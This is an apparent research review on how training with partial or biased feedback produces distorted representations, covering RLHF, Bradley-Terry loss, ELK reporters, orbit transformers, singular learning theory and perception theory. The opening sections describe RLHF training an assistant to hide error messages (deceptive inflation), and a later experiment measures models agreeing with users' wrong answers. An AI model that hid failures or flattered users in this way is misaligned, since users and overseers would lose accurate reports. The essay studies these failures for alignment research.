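An assistant that shows errors has a true average return of 2, and the user also estimates it at 2. One that hides errors has a true average of 0.5, but the user estimates it at 2.75, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. A user who thought there was more than a 40 percent chance that an empty log concealed a failure could prevent this, because an empty log would then look worse to them than an error message. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version, the assistant's behaviour changed exactly where their theory predicted.

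Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure takes one of two forms, provided the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose RLHF prefers a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. The difference between its apparent and true returns must then be larger than the best policy's. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the evaluator either overestimates this policy more than the best one or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". For example, an assistant overjustifies if it prints a long log that the user doesn't want in order to prove that an installation worked.

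### When modelling those beliefs helps

Even if the training system uses an exact model of the user's beliefs, it cannot rule out the returns in the last column of the table. After a log that shows success, the user expects a return of 6 under both sets of returns, as the average of 6 and 6 under the true returns and of 1 and 11 under the others. The two sets therefore lead to the same choices in every comparison. But under the second set, hiding errors has an average return of 3 and showing them −0.5, so the system could still train the assistant to hide errors.

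Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains open. Two return functions fit the same feedback if and only if they differ by a constant plus a change that meets two conditions:

1. The change averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees.
2. The change could result from giving a reward to each state and adding these rewards up over the run.

They call the set of such changes the ambiguity, ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** is the table of beliefs and **Γ** turns rewards into returns. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines the returns up to a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

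The second condition can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a user sees empty logs from two computers. On the new computer, the user is 90 percent sure that an empty log means success, and on the old one only 50 percent sure. Otherwise, it means that the assistant didn't try. Let success be worth *x* and no attempt be worth *y* on both computers, and let an error message count as zero. Comparing empty logs with error messages on each computer then reveals two averages, for example

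0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 5.4

0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 3

The only solution is *x* = 6 and *y* = 0. With one computer there would be one equation and many solutions. The user never finds out what happened when a log was empty, but the two different levels of trust are enough to determine *x* and *y* separately.

This calculation requires knowing the beliefs. If the system assumed 80 percent for the new computer instead of 90, it would infer values of 7 and −1. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. This guarantee weakens as the beliefs get closer to leaving an ambiguity.

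Lang and colleagues also tested the idea on four small cases with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The theory explains only two of these successes; in the third, some ambiguity remained, and they attribute the result to luck. Real evaluators would be much harder to model, because nobody has a probability for every state of a complicated system. They suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about, or combining partial views that are easy to get with some full inspections that take more effort.

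### A truthful judge and a biased score

Feedback from a judge who sees everything and never lies can still make a model less accurate if the scoring rule is based on a wrong interpretation of the judge's answers. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a language model that predicts what happens when a robot arm pushes a small cube past a protected object.

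The judge sees what actually happened and picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer to it. The Bradley-Terry loss then rewards the model for giving the winner a higher probability than the loser:

loss = −log [*p*(winner) / (*p*(winner) + *p*(loser))]

But a candidate can win many comparisons even if it never happens. Suppose a ball stops on the left in 60 percent of trials and on the right in 40 percent, and never in the middle. When it stops on the right, "middle" is closer than "left", so "middle" beats "left" in 40 percent of their comparisons. For the same reason, it beats "right" in 60 percent of theirs. If all pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when the model gives probabilities of about 43 percent to left, 33 percent to middle and 25 percent to right. The true probabilities have an infinite loss, because they imply that "middle" never wins a comparison, and it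 sometimes does.

This is a biased objective and not a case of observational equivalence, because the accurate model scores worse than the distorted one. A scoring rule that accounts for the judge's method can recover the true probabilities from the comparisons. "Left" beats "middle" only when the ball stops on the left, so the frequency of that result gives the 60 percent. "Right" beats "middle" only when the ball stops on the right, which gives the 40 percent in the same way.

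Shi and colleagues found the same thing in the robot task. Each push had 12 possible outcomes, and they calculated the true probabilities by running 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. The model started out accurate, and its hazard probabilities on new layouts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Bradley-Terry training then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs for that push. Three comparison models put at most 1.4 points on such outcomes. One was trained on the actual outcomes, one on the same comparisons with a rule that accounted for the judge's method, and one, a control, on its own predictions.

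More comparisons did not reduce the shift, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per push and about 38 to 43 points with 64 or more. Shi and colleagues had calculated beforehand that the lowest loss would put an average of 37.9 points on such outcomes.

The practical harm was smaller than one might expect from these figures. The retrained model overestimated hazards and wrongly rejected about 13 percent of pushes, up from 1.7 percent. Resetting the threshold for rejecting a push removed most of the loss from worse decisions to accept or reject pushes, but this requires the true probabilities that the feedback was supposed to replace. Nearly half of the misplaced probability was on physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube being both below the table and on it. When the researchers excluded these, the shift was still about 29 points, but the average loss was small and might have been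 due to chance.

The study covers one simulated task, one small model and one kind of judge. The 80 runs also omit some outcomes that could occur in reality, and a finer set of 252 runs reduced the shift by about 13 to 14 percent. But the main finding does not depend on the model, because the distorted optimum follows from the true probabilities, the choice of candidates and the judge's rule.

### Attempts to favour the direct translator

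A better scoring rule can correct this kind of bias, but it cannot distinguish the two reporters when every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to distinguish them, either by collecting labels that the human simulator would get wrong or by adding a penalty that would be harder for it to avoid. They found a possible counterexample to each.

| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
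|---|---|---|
| Ask someone to operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label the result | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | A reporter could spot every trick that people can think of and still miss the rest |
| Use AI assistants to improve human understanding | People could label harder cases | The predictor may learn things that would cost too much to discover through science |
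| Search for the model of the world that would help people predict best | People could use what the predictor has learned | The best model may have no concept of a diamond |
| Penalise complex reporters | The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating it may be even more complex |
| Penalise slow reporters | The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be quicker than searching a huge predictor |
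| Penalise reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's calculation | The predictor may work out the theft before the footage | It may work out what people will believe even earlier |
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor | A human simulator could check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense for any other |
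| Penalise inconsistent answers | The human simulator may admit obvious tampering but deny subtle tampering in a nearly identical case | A reporter could learn to give answers that merely look consistent |

The penalty on late steps can fail. Suppose a robber rigs the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is not yet settled. A reporter penalized for using late steps could therefore report what people will believe instead of what happens to the diamond.

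Some of the proposals might work well in practice despite these counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they rejected a proposal if they could imagine any plausible case in which it failed. They thought penalties on computation were among the more promising proposals, especially when combined with consistency checks. Christiano put the chance that a fully reliable solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but their theorem covers only procedures that treat equally capable systems alike. It does not rule out a suitable inductive bias or methods that examine internal states.

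*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a description of the evaluator to each training example, including how easy the evaluator is to mislead. When people later use the model, they describe a reliable evaluator instead, hoping the model will adjust its answers.

In one experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a description gave the model its value. The researchers then tested the model with a description that set *s* to 0, a value it had never seen. It accepted wrong answers 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without descriptions and 47.6 percent for one trained with shuffled descriptions. But the method worked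 in only six of nine training runs.

In a second experiment, a model was trained on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked for unbiased ones. Of its responses, 64.8 percent were even-handed, up from 49.8 percent without labels but below the original model's 82.0 percent.

The addition experiment is also easier than the vault because part of the training directly rewarded the truth. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model received more reward for correcting the user than for agreeing. In the vault, no label rewards a reporter for revealing tampering that the evaluators cannot detect. A model asked to satisfy a perfect evaluator might report the information it has, or it might only simulate a more careful person watching the same footage.

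## What decides which representation a learner settles on

When several representations earn the same score, a learner's inductive bias decides which one it settles on. This bias comes from its architecture, the format of its inputs, any preference for simple solutions, its starting point and the order in which it learns things. Changing only the starting point made fifty copies of one image classifier differ on pixelated photographs.

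Input format alone can decide whether a learner settles on an accurate representation or a distorted one. In the four-state world, the left bit is the correct answer and state 11 is missing from training. Suppose a learner receives each state as a number and treats a new state like the nearest one it has seen. If the left bit counts for 2 and the right bit for 1, then 10 becomes 2 and 11 becomes 3. The nearest neighbour of 11 is 10, so the learner correctly answers 1. If the right bit counts for 2 and the left bit for 1, then 10 becomes 1 and 01 becomes 2. The nearest neighbour of 11 is now 01, so the learner wrongly answers 0, even though it scores 100 percent in training with either format.

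The second format would have been better if the correct answer in state 11 had been 0. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorem holds, loosely, that if any rule could have produced the data, no learning method does better than another on average.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity,

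*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *F* is the force between a planet and the sun, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses leave open, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the taxi study, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained the transformer to predict the planets' next positions. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

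They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it a little further, to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the true forces at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, the model predicted only the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues summarised its predictions with symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one of them the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so distance had no effect. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples when they repeated it with a simple comparison model that received the true masses and positions.

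Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the five samples were random draws from the same test set. If no short formula fits the predictions, the search may return a different bad formula each time. The test does show that the force predictions did not follow Newton's law. The transformer did no better in a version with only two bodies of similar mass, which should have made the force easier to learn.

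### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system. To test more of them at once, Vafa and colleagues designed an inductive bias probe. They create many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each one, and compare the copies' predictions on new inputs. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the new inputs have no single correct answer. The probe measures which inputs the model tends to treat alike.

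Let *φ*(*x*) be the state that input *x* leads to, and let *m*(*x*) be the answer of a copy of the model after fine-tuning. With yes-or-no labels, the two measures are

respecting states = Pr(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′))

distinguishing states = 1 − Pr(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′))

with the probabilities taken over datasets and pairs of inputs. A model that always gives the same answer respects states perfectly but doesn't distinguish any. A learner with the grouping 0011 also respects states perfectly, but it can never give different answers in 00 and 01, or in 10 and 11. If coin tosses decide the labels, it scores 1/3 for distinguishing states, compared with 1/2 for a learner that keeps all four apart. Vafa and colleagues rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

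The state of a solar system varies continuously, so for each pair of orbits the probe compares how similar the model's predictions are with how similar an ideal learner's are. The orbit model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The probe gives clearer numbers for two simpler worlds, Othello and what Vafa and colleagues call a lattice, in which a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a row of five positions. They trained five kinds of network on sequences of moves: RNNs, LSTMs and the two versions of Mamba, which update a running summary as they read a sequence, and a transformer, which can look back at all of it. Every network's top prediction was a legal move 100 percent of the time in the lattice and at least 99 percent of the time in Othello.

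| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The lattice results show the effect of architecture. All five networks learned from the same data and made no illegal moves. But when different inputs led to the same position, the LSTM treated them alike far more consistently than the transformer did.

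The networks were also more likely to confuse states that allow the same next moves. In the lattice, the three middle positions all allow the marker to go left, go right or stay. In Othello, two different boards can have the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing such boards was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five networks showed a similar gap in both worlds. One might expect this merging, because training on next moves rewards only the distinctions that affect the next move.

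But the lattice networks must still be storing the middle positions in some form, because otherwise they would have made illegal moves when they reached the end of the row. They must be failing to use that information when they learn a new task from a few examples.

A representation can also score low on the probe and still be useful. Training on Othello moves lowered the transformer's score for distinguishing boards, from 0.84 to 0.62, but the trained transformer learned to tell which colour had more tiles with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for an untrained one. Across the networks, however, probe results correlated with success on new tasks of this kind, at between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the task and the measure.

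### Bins, noise and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit model's failure to features of its design in *From Kepler to Newton*. One was the format of its inputs. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own embedding, a list of numbers that started out random. The embeddings of neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike at first than those of distant bins, and the model had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

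It only partly succeeded. The best linear formula Liu and colleagues found for reading the true coordinates off the embeddings had an R-squared of about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the embeddings, a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clumps. A model with such a poor map would have trouble computing the distances used in Newton's law, although the model may have stored a better map in a form that a linear formula misses. Using more bins makes the map harder to learn. In a simpler task with one coordinate and up to 1,024 bins, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

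Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem but creates another. When the model predicts a long path, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to past positions during training, which trained the model to recover from small errors.

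When the improved model received 100 past positions as input, its internal states encoded the shape and direction of the ellipse, as Kepler's approach would require, and it still did not learn Newton's law. The force appeared clearly in the internal states only when Liu and colleagues limited the input to two past positions. The table gives the R-squared for predicting each kind of variable from the internal states.

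| Past positions the model sees | Force variables | Ellipse variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A standard approximation explains why a short memory favours forces. If Δ*t* is the time between observations,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

A model given two positions has every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which it has to compute by dividing the force by the planet's mass. A model given 100 positions can instead fit a curve through them and extend it.

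This falls short of a full discovery of Newton's law, because the sun had the same mass in every simulation here and the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the original experiment, the sun's mass varied and cannot be determined from two positions. Every model also received the planet's current position, which was enough to calculate the force. The R-squared values therefore measure how directly a model represents the force, and a model with a lower value may still contain the information needed to calculate it.

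### Whether the orbit models were tied

These models differed in how well they predicted orbits, so they are not a good example of observational equivalence. Liu and colleagues found that models with longer memories predicted future positions more accurately, and they attribute this to an ellipse being less sensitive to noise when it is fitted to many points. With the best settings for each type, models that received ordinary numbers also outperformed those that received bins at every amount of training data. An engineer who chose by prediction error would therefore pick the ellipse model over the one that represents forces.

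With exact positions, a single planet and a fixed sun, ideal versions of the two models would predict the same path, because Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses. Their predictions would differ for a spacecraft that fires its engine, because its path is no longer an ellipse. The orbit experiments show that design choices affect what a network represents, but they don't show this among networks with equal scores.

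### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the outcomes match more closely. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each network draws one picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Users picked their favourites from 15 pictures, and the program mutated the networks behind them to produce the next 15. One of the pictures is a roughly symmetrical skull.

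Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered design. They then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design, starting from random values, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. The pixels are the only possible inputs, so comparing the pictures covers everything the networks do.

Each unit inside these networks has a level of activity at every pixel, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the eyes, the mouth and the overall shape. In the trained network, the pictures are a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the last layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one fact in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because facts that should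 be separate interfere with each other.

The difference matters when someone changes the networks. Adjusting a single connection in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while every such adjustment in the trained network distorted the picture meaninglessly. Both networks produce the right colour for each pixel, but only the Picbreeder network represents the symmetry as a single fact that other pictures could reuse. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes fractured representations as equivalent to orderly ones on observed data but not under intervention.

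### How far the skull result generalises

The trained network might contain the same orderly features in a different coordinate system, which would make the difference a harmless re-encoding. Kumar and colleagues tested this by looking at the network's activity in other coordinates and by changing many connections at once in random directions, and the disorder remained. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple, and when they trained networks with a more common type of unit.

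The comparison does not show that gradient descent is the cause. Picbreeder's users tended to keep symmetrical pictures, so their taste was an inductive bias. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, and later pictures inherited it. A 2011 experiment supports this explanation. When researchers set Picbreeder's pictures as fixed targets and ran its evolutionary algorithm to reproduce them without human guidance, the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. A fixed target may therefore matter more than the training method.

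These networks are also tiny, and each learned only one picture. Training on thousands of different skulls might make it worthwhile to represent symmetry once, but Kumar and colleagues leave this as an open question. Architecture also matters. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

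The evidence from large language models is much weaker, because nobody can inspect everything they do. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have learned either a single procedure for addition or separate procedures that both work.

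### Why a distorted solution persists

Once a learner has a distorted representation that scores well, further training may leave it in place or even restore it after a correction. The umbrella learner provides an example small enough to calculate. It puts the probability of rain at *p* = 0.4 and the loss from getting wet at *v* = 5, when the true values are 0.2 and 10. Suppose training scores only its estimate of the average loss without an umbrella, which is really 2:

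*L* = (*pv* − 2)²

The distorted values give exactly 2, so gradient descent doesn't change them.

If someone corrects the belief to 0.2 but leaves the valuation at 5, the estimate falls to 1 and training starts again. Each small step changes *p* in proportion to *v* and *v* in proportion to *p*, which keeps *p*² − *v*² constant. Training stops when *pv* = 2 again, and the only positive values that meet both conditions are *p* ≈ 0.40 and *v* ≈ 5.01. Training has therefore almost completely undone the correction. Nearly all of the change was in the belief because the loss was initially 25 times as sensitive to a change in the belief as to the same change in the valuation.

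The result depends on the units in which the learner stores the valuation. If it uses hundreds, so that 5 becomes 0.05, the same correction leads to a belief of about 0.21 and a valuation of about 9.3 in the original units, both close to the truth. The learner's experience is the same with either unit, and only the scale of one internal number differs.

In a network, the read-out corresponds to the valuation. It adapts to whatever representation it receives, so correcting only the representation makes the answers worse until the read-out adapts to the change. Further training may instead restore the distortion.

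Later training also starts from the representation that earlier training produced. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network that learns the two sides of a skull separately would have to merge them later, which may take a lot of data or computation. They suggest that language models face a similar problem because the models learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus requires some arithmetic before a model has learned arithmetic in general, so the model may develop separate arithmetic shortcuts for calculus. This is speculation, but *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) has begun to test how fractured representations in Picbreeder networks affect later learning. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill while a network learns a new one.

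### Drift caused by noise

Tied solutions are less stable in practice than this suggests, because most training is noisy. Suppose training scores the umbrella learner day by day. Without an umbrella, it loses 10 on a rainy day and nothing on a dry one, so its estimate of 2 is wrong every day even though it is right on average. Each day's error moves *p* and *v* a little. If *e* is the error and *η* sets the size of the steps, one step multiplies *p*² − *v*² by

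1 − 4*η*²*e*²

With small steps this is slightly less than 1, so the gap between *p* and *v* gradually closes. The learner drifts along the curve *pv* = 2 towards the point where *p* and *v* are equal. That is the flattest point on the curve, where small changes to *p* and *v* affect the estimate least.

The drift depends on the units in which the learner stores the valuation, not on accuracy. If the learner stores it in hundreds, its belief falls from 0.4, passes the true value of 0.2 and continues towards 0.14. In the original units, the belief rises towards 1.41, which is not a possible probability. Noise can therefore move a learner out of a distorted solution, but also past an accurate one.

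### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how a preference for flat regions of the loss landscape competes with accuracy. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to argue that training data shape a network's internal structure, and that safety researchers need to understand how.

The theory mostly concerns Bayesian learners. Such a learner spreads its probability over all the possible settings *w* of a network. After *n* examples, the probability of a region *U* is proportional to

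*Z*(*U*) = ∫ exp(−*nℓ*(*w*)) *φ*(*w*) d*w*

where *ℓ* is the average loss and *φ* is the probability that the learner gave each setting at the start. When *n* is large,

−log *Z*(*U*) ≈ *nℓ*(*u*) + *λ* log *n*

Here *u* is the best setting in the region. The local learning coefficient, *λ*, measures complexity. It is lower when more of the settings around *u* do almost as well.

Suppose two regions each contain a perfect setting. Moving a distance *w* away from it raises the loss by *w*² in the first region and by *w*⁴ in the second. With 10,000 examples, the data rule out settings with a loss much above 1/10,000. The remaining settings lie within about 0.01 of the perfect one in the first region and within about 0.1 in the second, so the second, flatter region keeps about ten times as much probability. *λ* is 1/2 in the first region and 1/4 in the second, and the second region's advantage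 grows with the fourth root of the number of examples, *n*.

This is consistent with the earlier result that data never change a Bayesian learner's odds between equivalent hypotheses. The odds between the two perfect settings stay the same, but the data rule out more of the imperfect settings around one than around the other, which changes the odds between the two regions.

A flat region can even win with a higher loss. If the simpler solution's loss is higher by Δ*ℓ* and its coefficient is lower by Δ*λ*, the learner prefers it as long as

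*n*/log *n* < Δ*λ*/Δ*ℓ*

The training data affect Δ*ℓ* directly. Suppose a shortcut fails in 1 percent of training examples, each failure adds 1 to the loss, and its coefficient is lower by 5. The learner then prefers the shortcut until it has seen about 4,200 examples. If the shortcut fails in 10 percent of examples, the learner abandons it after about 280. If it never fails in training, Δ*ℓ* is zero and the learner prefers it however much data it gets. (These figures ignore smaller terms in the formula.)

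Simplicity sometimes favours the accurate solution. One law of gravity, for example, is simpler than a separate rule for every kind of orbit. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that representing the process behind the data can be a good way to compress the data. They describe a study of transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a general solution and later settled on one that memorised the training problems. The general solution had the lower estimated *λ*.

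In other cases the distorted solution is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a rule of thumb that follows human instructions in most training examples may be simpler than the values behind those instructions. A compact representation may also lack useful structure. Kumar and colleagues note that the shortest description of a single skull might have no separate control for its mouth. Living things also have a reason to keep representations simple, because perceiving more can take more energy.

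The theory predicts how Bayesian learners behave, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which does not always find the settings a Bayesian learner would consider most probable. The regression study suggests that networks trained this way can behave like Bayesian learners, with more training steps having a similar effect to more data, but it tested only small networks on an artificial task.

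## Whether evolution favours distorted perception

Natural selection acts on outcomes, and many vision scientists expect it to favour accurate perception. Stephen Palmer, for example, writes in his textbook *Vision Science* (1999) that vision is useful only if it is reasonably accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his co-authors argue that selection generally works against accuracy. Their claim is stronger than observational equivalence, because they expect accurate perceivers to lose to distorted ones, not just tie with them.

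Hoffman calls his alternative the interface theory of perception. *Objects of consciousness* (Hoffman and Prakash, 2014) explains it by comparing perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a file may be a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, but the file itself isn't blue or rectangular. The icon is useful because it hides the computer's circuits. In the same way, they argue, evolution has given each species percepts that guide its behaviour without resembling the world. Physical objects are the icons, and space and time are the desktop. One objection is that anyone who believed this should be willing to grab a cobra by the tail. They reply that you can lose real work by dragging an icon to the trash, even though the icon looks nothing like the file.

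### The territory game

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, simulated contests between accurate and simplified perception. In the basic game, two animals choose from three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food, and an animal's payoff is the food in its territory. An animal using the "truth" strategy sees the exact amounts and takes the best territory available. An animal using the "simple" strategy sees a territory as green if the amount is above a threshold and red if it isn't, and picks a green one at random if it can.

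Gathering more information takes more time and energy. The simple strategy uses 3 bits and truth uses about 20, so the simple strategy always chooses first when the two meet. Each strategy also loses energy for every bit it uses. The table gives the average payoffs before subtracting this energy, calculated from Mark and colleagues' formulas with a threshold of 58, which is close to the best one.

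| | Against simple | Against truth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple earns | 59.1 | 69.7 |
| Truth earns | 55.1 | 63.0 |

A strategy takes over a large population if it earns more than its rival against both kinds of opponent. The simple strategy does this here even if perception uses no energy, but only because it chooses first. If a coin toss decided the order, truth would earn 65.3 against simple, and simple would earn 57.2 against truth, so truth would take over. The simple strategy would then win only if each bit of information used energy worth more than about 0.36 units of food, or about 7 units in total for truth and 1 for simple.

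Mark and colleagues also tried more complex worlds. With seven territories and four unrelated resources, the truth strategy could lose up to 11.6 percent of its payoff to gathering information and still drive out a simple strategy based on only one resource. When the four resources rose and fell together, that limit dropped to about 1 percent, because information about one resource was nearly as good as information about all four. In another game, they gave animals increasing numbers of evenly spaced categories. The payoff stopped rising at about ten boundaries, even when nothing was deducted for information. Beyond that point, selection would not favour extra accuracy, and would work against it if acquiring it reduced the payoff at all.

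### Payoffs that peak in the middle

The simple strategy leaves out information, but it keeps the order of amounts, since a green territory always has more food than a red one. Mark and colleagues next tested a strategy that doesn't keep the order. They changed the payoffs so that 50 units of a resource were best and both larger and smaller amounts were worse, as with salt or water. Three strategies competed:

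- Truth sees the exact amount and knows what each amount is worth.
- The ordered strategy has three categories, each covering one continuous range of amounts.
- The interface strategy also has three categories, but groups amounts by payoff. One category covers the best amounts in the middle, another covers the ranges on either side, and the last covers both extremes.

An animal with the interface strategy cannot tell a very small amount from a very large one. The table gives the average payoffs when gathering information does not reduce them.

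| | Against ordered | Against interface | Against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered earns | 60.15 | 59.05 | 58.11 |
| Interface earns | 63.19 | 61.77 | 60.83 |
| Truth earns | 65.72 | 64.46 | 63.43 |

The interface strategy beats the ordered one with the same number of categories, so distortion has an advantage here. But the truth strategy beats both until gathering its information reduces its payoff by about 4.3 percent, at which point the interface strategy takes over. The threshold fell to 2.8 percent with 30 territories and to 0.5 percent with 30 resources. Mark and colleagues conclude only that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction. They also list many simplifications, such as infinite populations and animals that never learn.

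The advantage of distortion depends on a limited number of categories or a payoff penalty for information. In their study of the four-state world, Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues point out that dividing a representation's categories more finely can never lower the best payoff it allows, as long as the extra distinctions carry no penalty. For example, an interface animal that learned to tell the two extremes apart could still avoid both. Its payoff would then equal the original animal's, minus any penalty for the extra distinction.

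### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

The best-known argument for the interface theory doesn't need these costs. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, compare two strategies that receive the same percepts and know the same probabilities and payoffs. Let P(*w* | *x*) be the probability of world state *w* given percept *x*, and let *f*(*w*) be the payoff in that state. The strategies assign different values to a percept:

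truth: *T*(*x*) = *f*(*w*ₓ), where *w*ₓ is the most probable state given *x*

fitness: *F*(*x*) = Σ P(*w* | *x*) × *f*(*w*), summed over all states

Each strategy then chooses the option whose percept has the highest value. The paper illustrates the difference with three foods and two percepts:

| Food | Payoff | Probability given percept 1 | Probability given percept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
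| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The truth strategy treats percept 1 as food B, worth 4, and percept 2 as food C, worth 3, so it chooses percept 1. Its average payoff is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5. The fitness strategy takes into account the higher chance of the very good food A under percept 2, so it chooses percept 2. Its average payoff is 4 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 6.6.

The theorem concerns how often this happens. Over all possible payoff functions and all possible prior probabilities of the world's states, the probability that the fitness strategy strictly dominates the truth strategy is at least

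(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of percepts. This bound is 50 percent for five percepts, 78 percent for ten and 98 percent for a hundred. A strategy that strictly dominates eventually drives its rival to extinction in a large population.

The truth strategy can at best match the fitness strategy, which chooses the percept with the highest average payoff. This part of the 2017 proof is secure, but the bound is less so. The proof estimates how often the two strategies choose the same percept by counting pairs of percepts, as if every pair were equally likely. But both strategies use the same probabilities and payoffs, so their choices should coincide more often than that. If each percept reveals the exact state of the world, the strategies always agree, however many percepts there are, and the bound fails.

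Averaging over all possible payoff functions raises the same problem as the no-free-lunch theorem. Real animals face particular payoffs, and the average gives little information about those.

### Perception or decision

The two strategies share a representation function, with the same percepts and the same accurate probabilities, but differ in their read-outs. The truth strategy loses because it discards every state except the most probable one before it considers payoffs. A person who ignored a 20 percent chance of a house fire because "no fire" was more likely would make the same mistake. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but it is not a reason to expect a distorted representation.

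Prakash and colleagues would answer that they adopted this framework only to compare the strategies on equal terms, and that they deny that perception infers states of the world at all. The journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), presents the theorem as showing what follows if perception does involve such inference. Even then, the theorem shows only that an animal should use all its probabilities, which an accurate perceiver can also do.

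An animal could also earn 6.6 without representing any foods, by storing only the number 5 for percept 1 and 6.6 for percept 2. In the example, this animal is observationally equivalent to one that stores all the probabilities, so selection would favour neither unless one used less energy.

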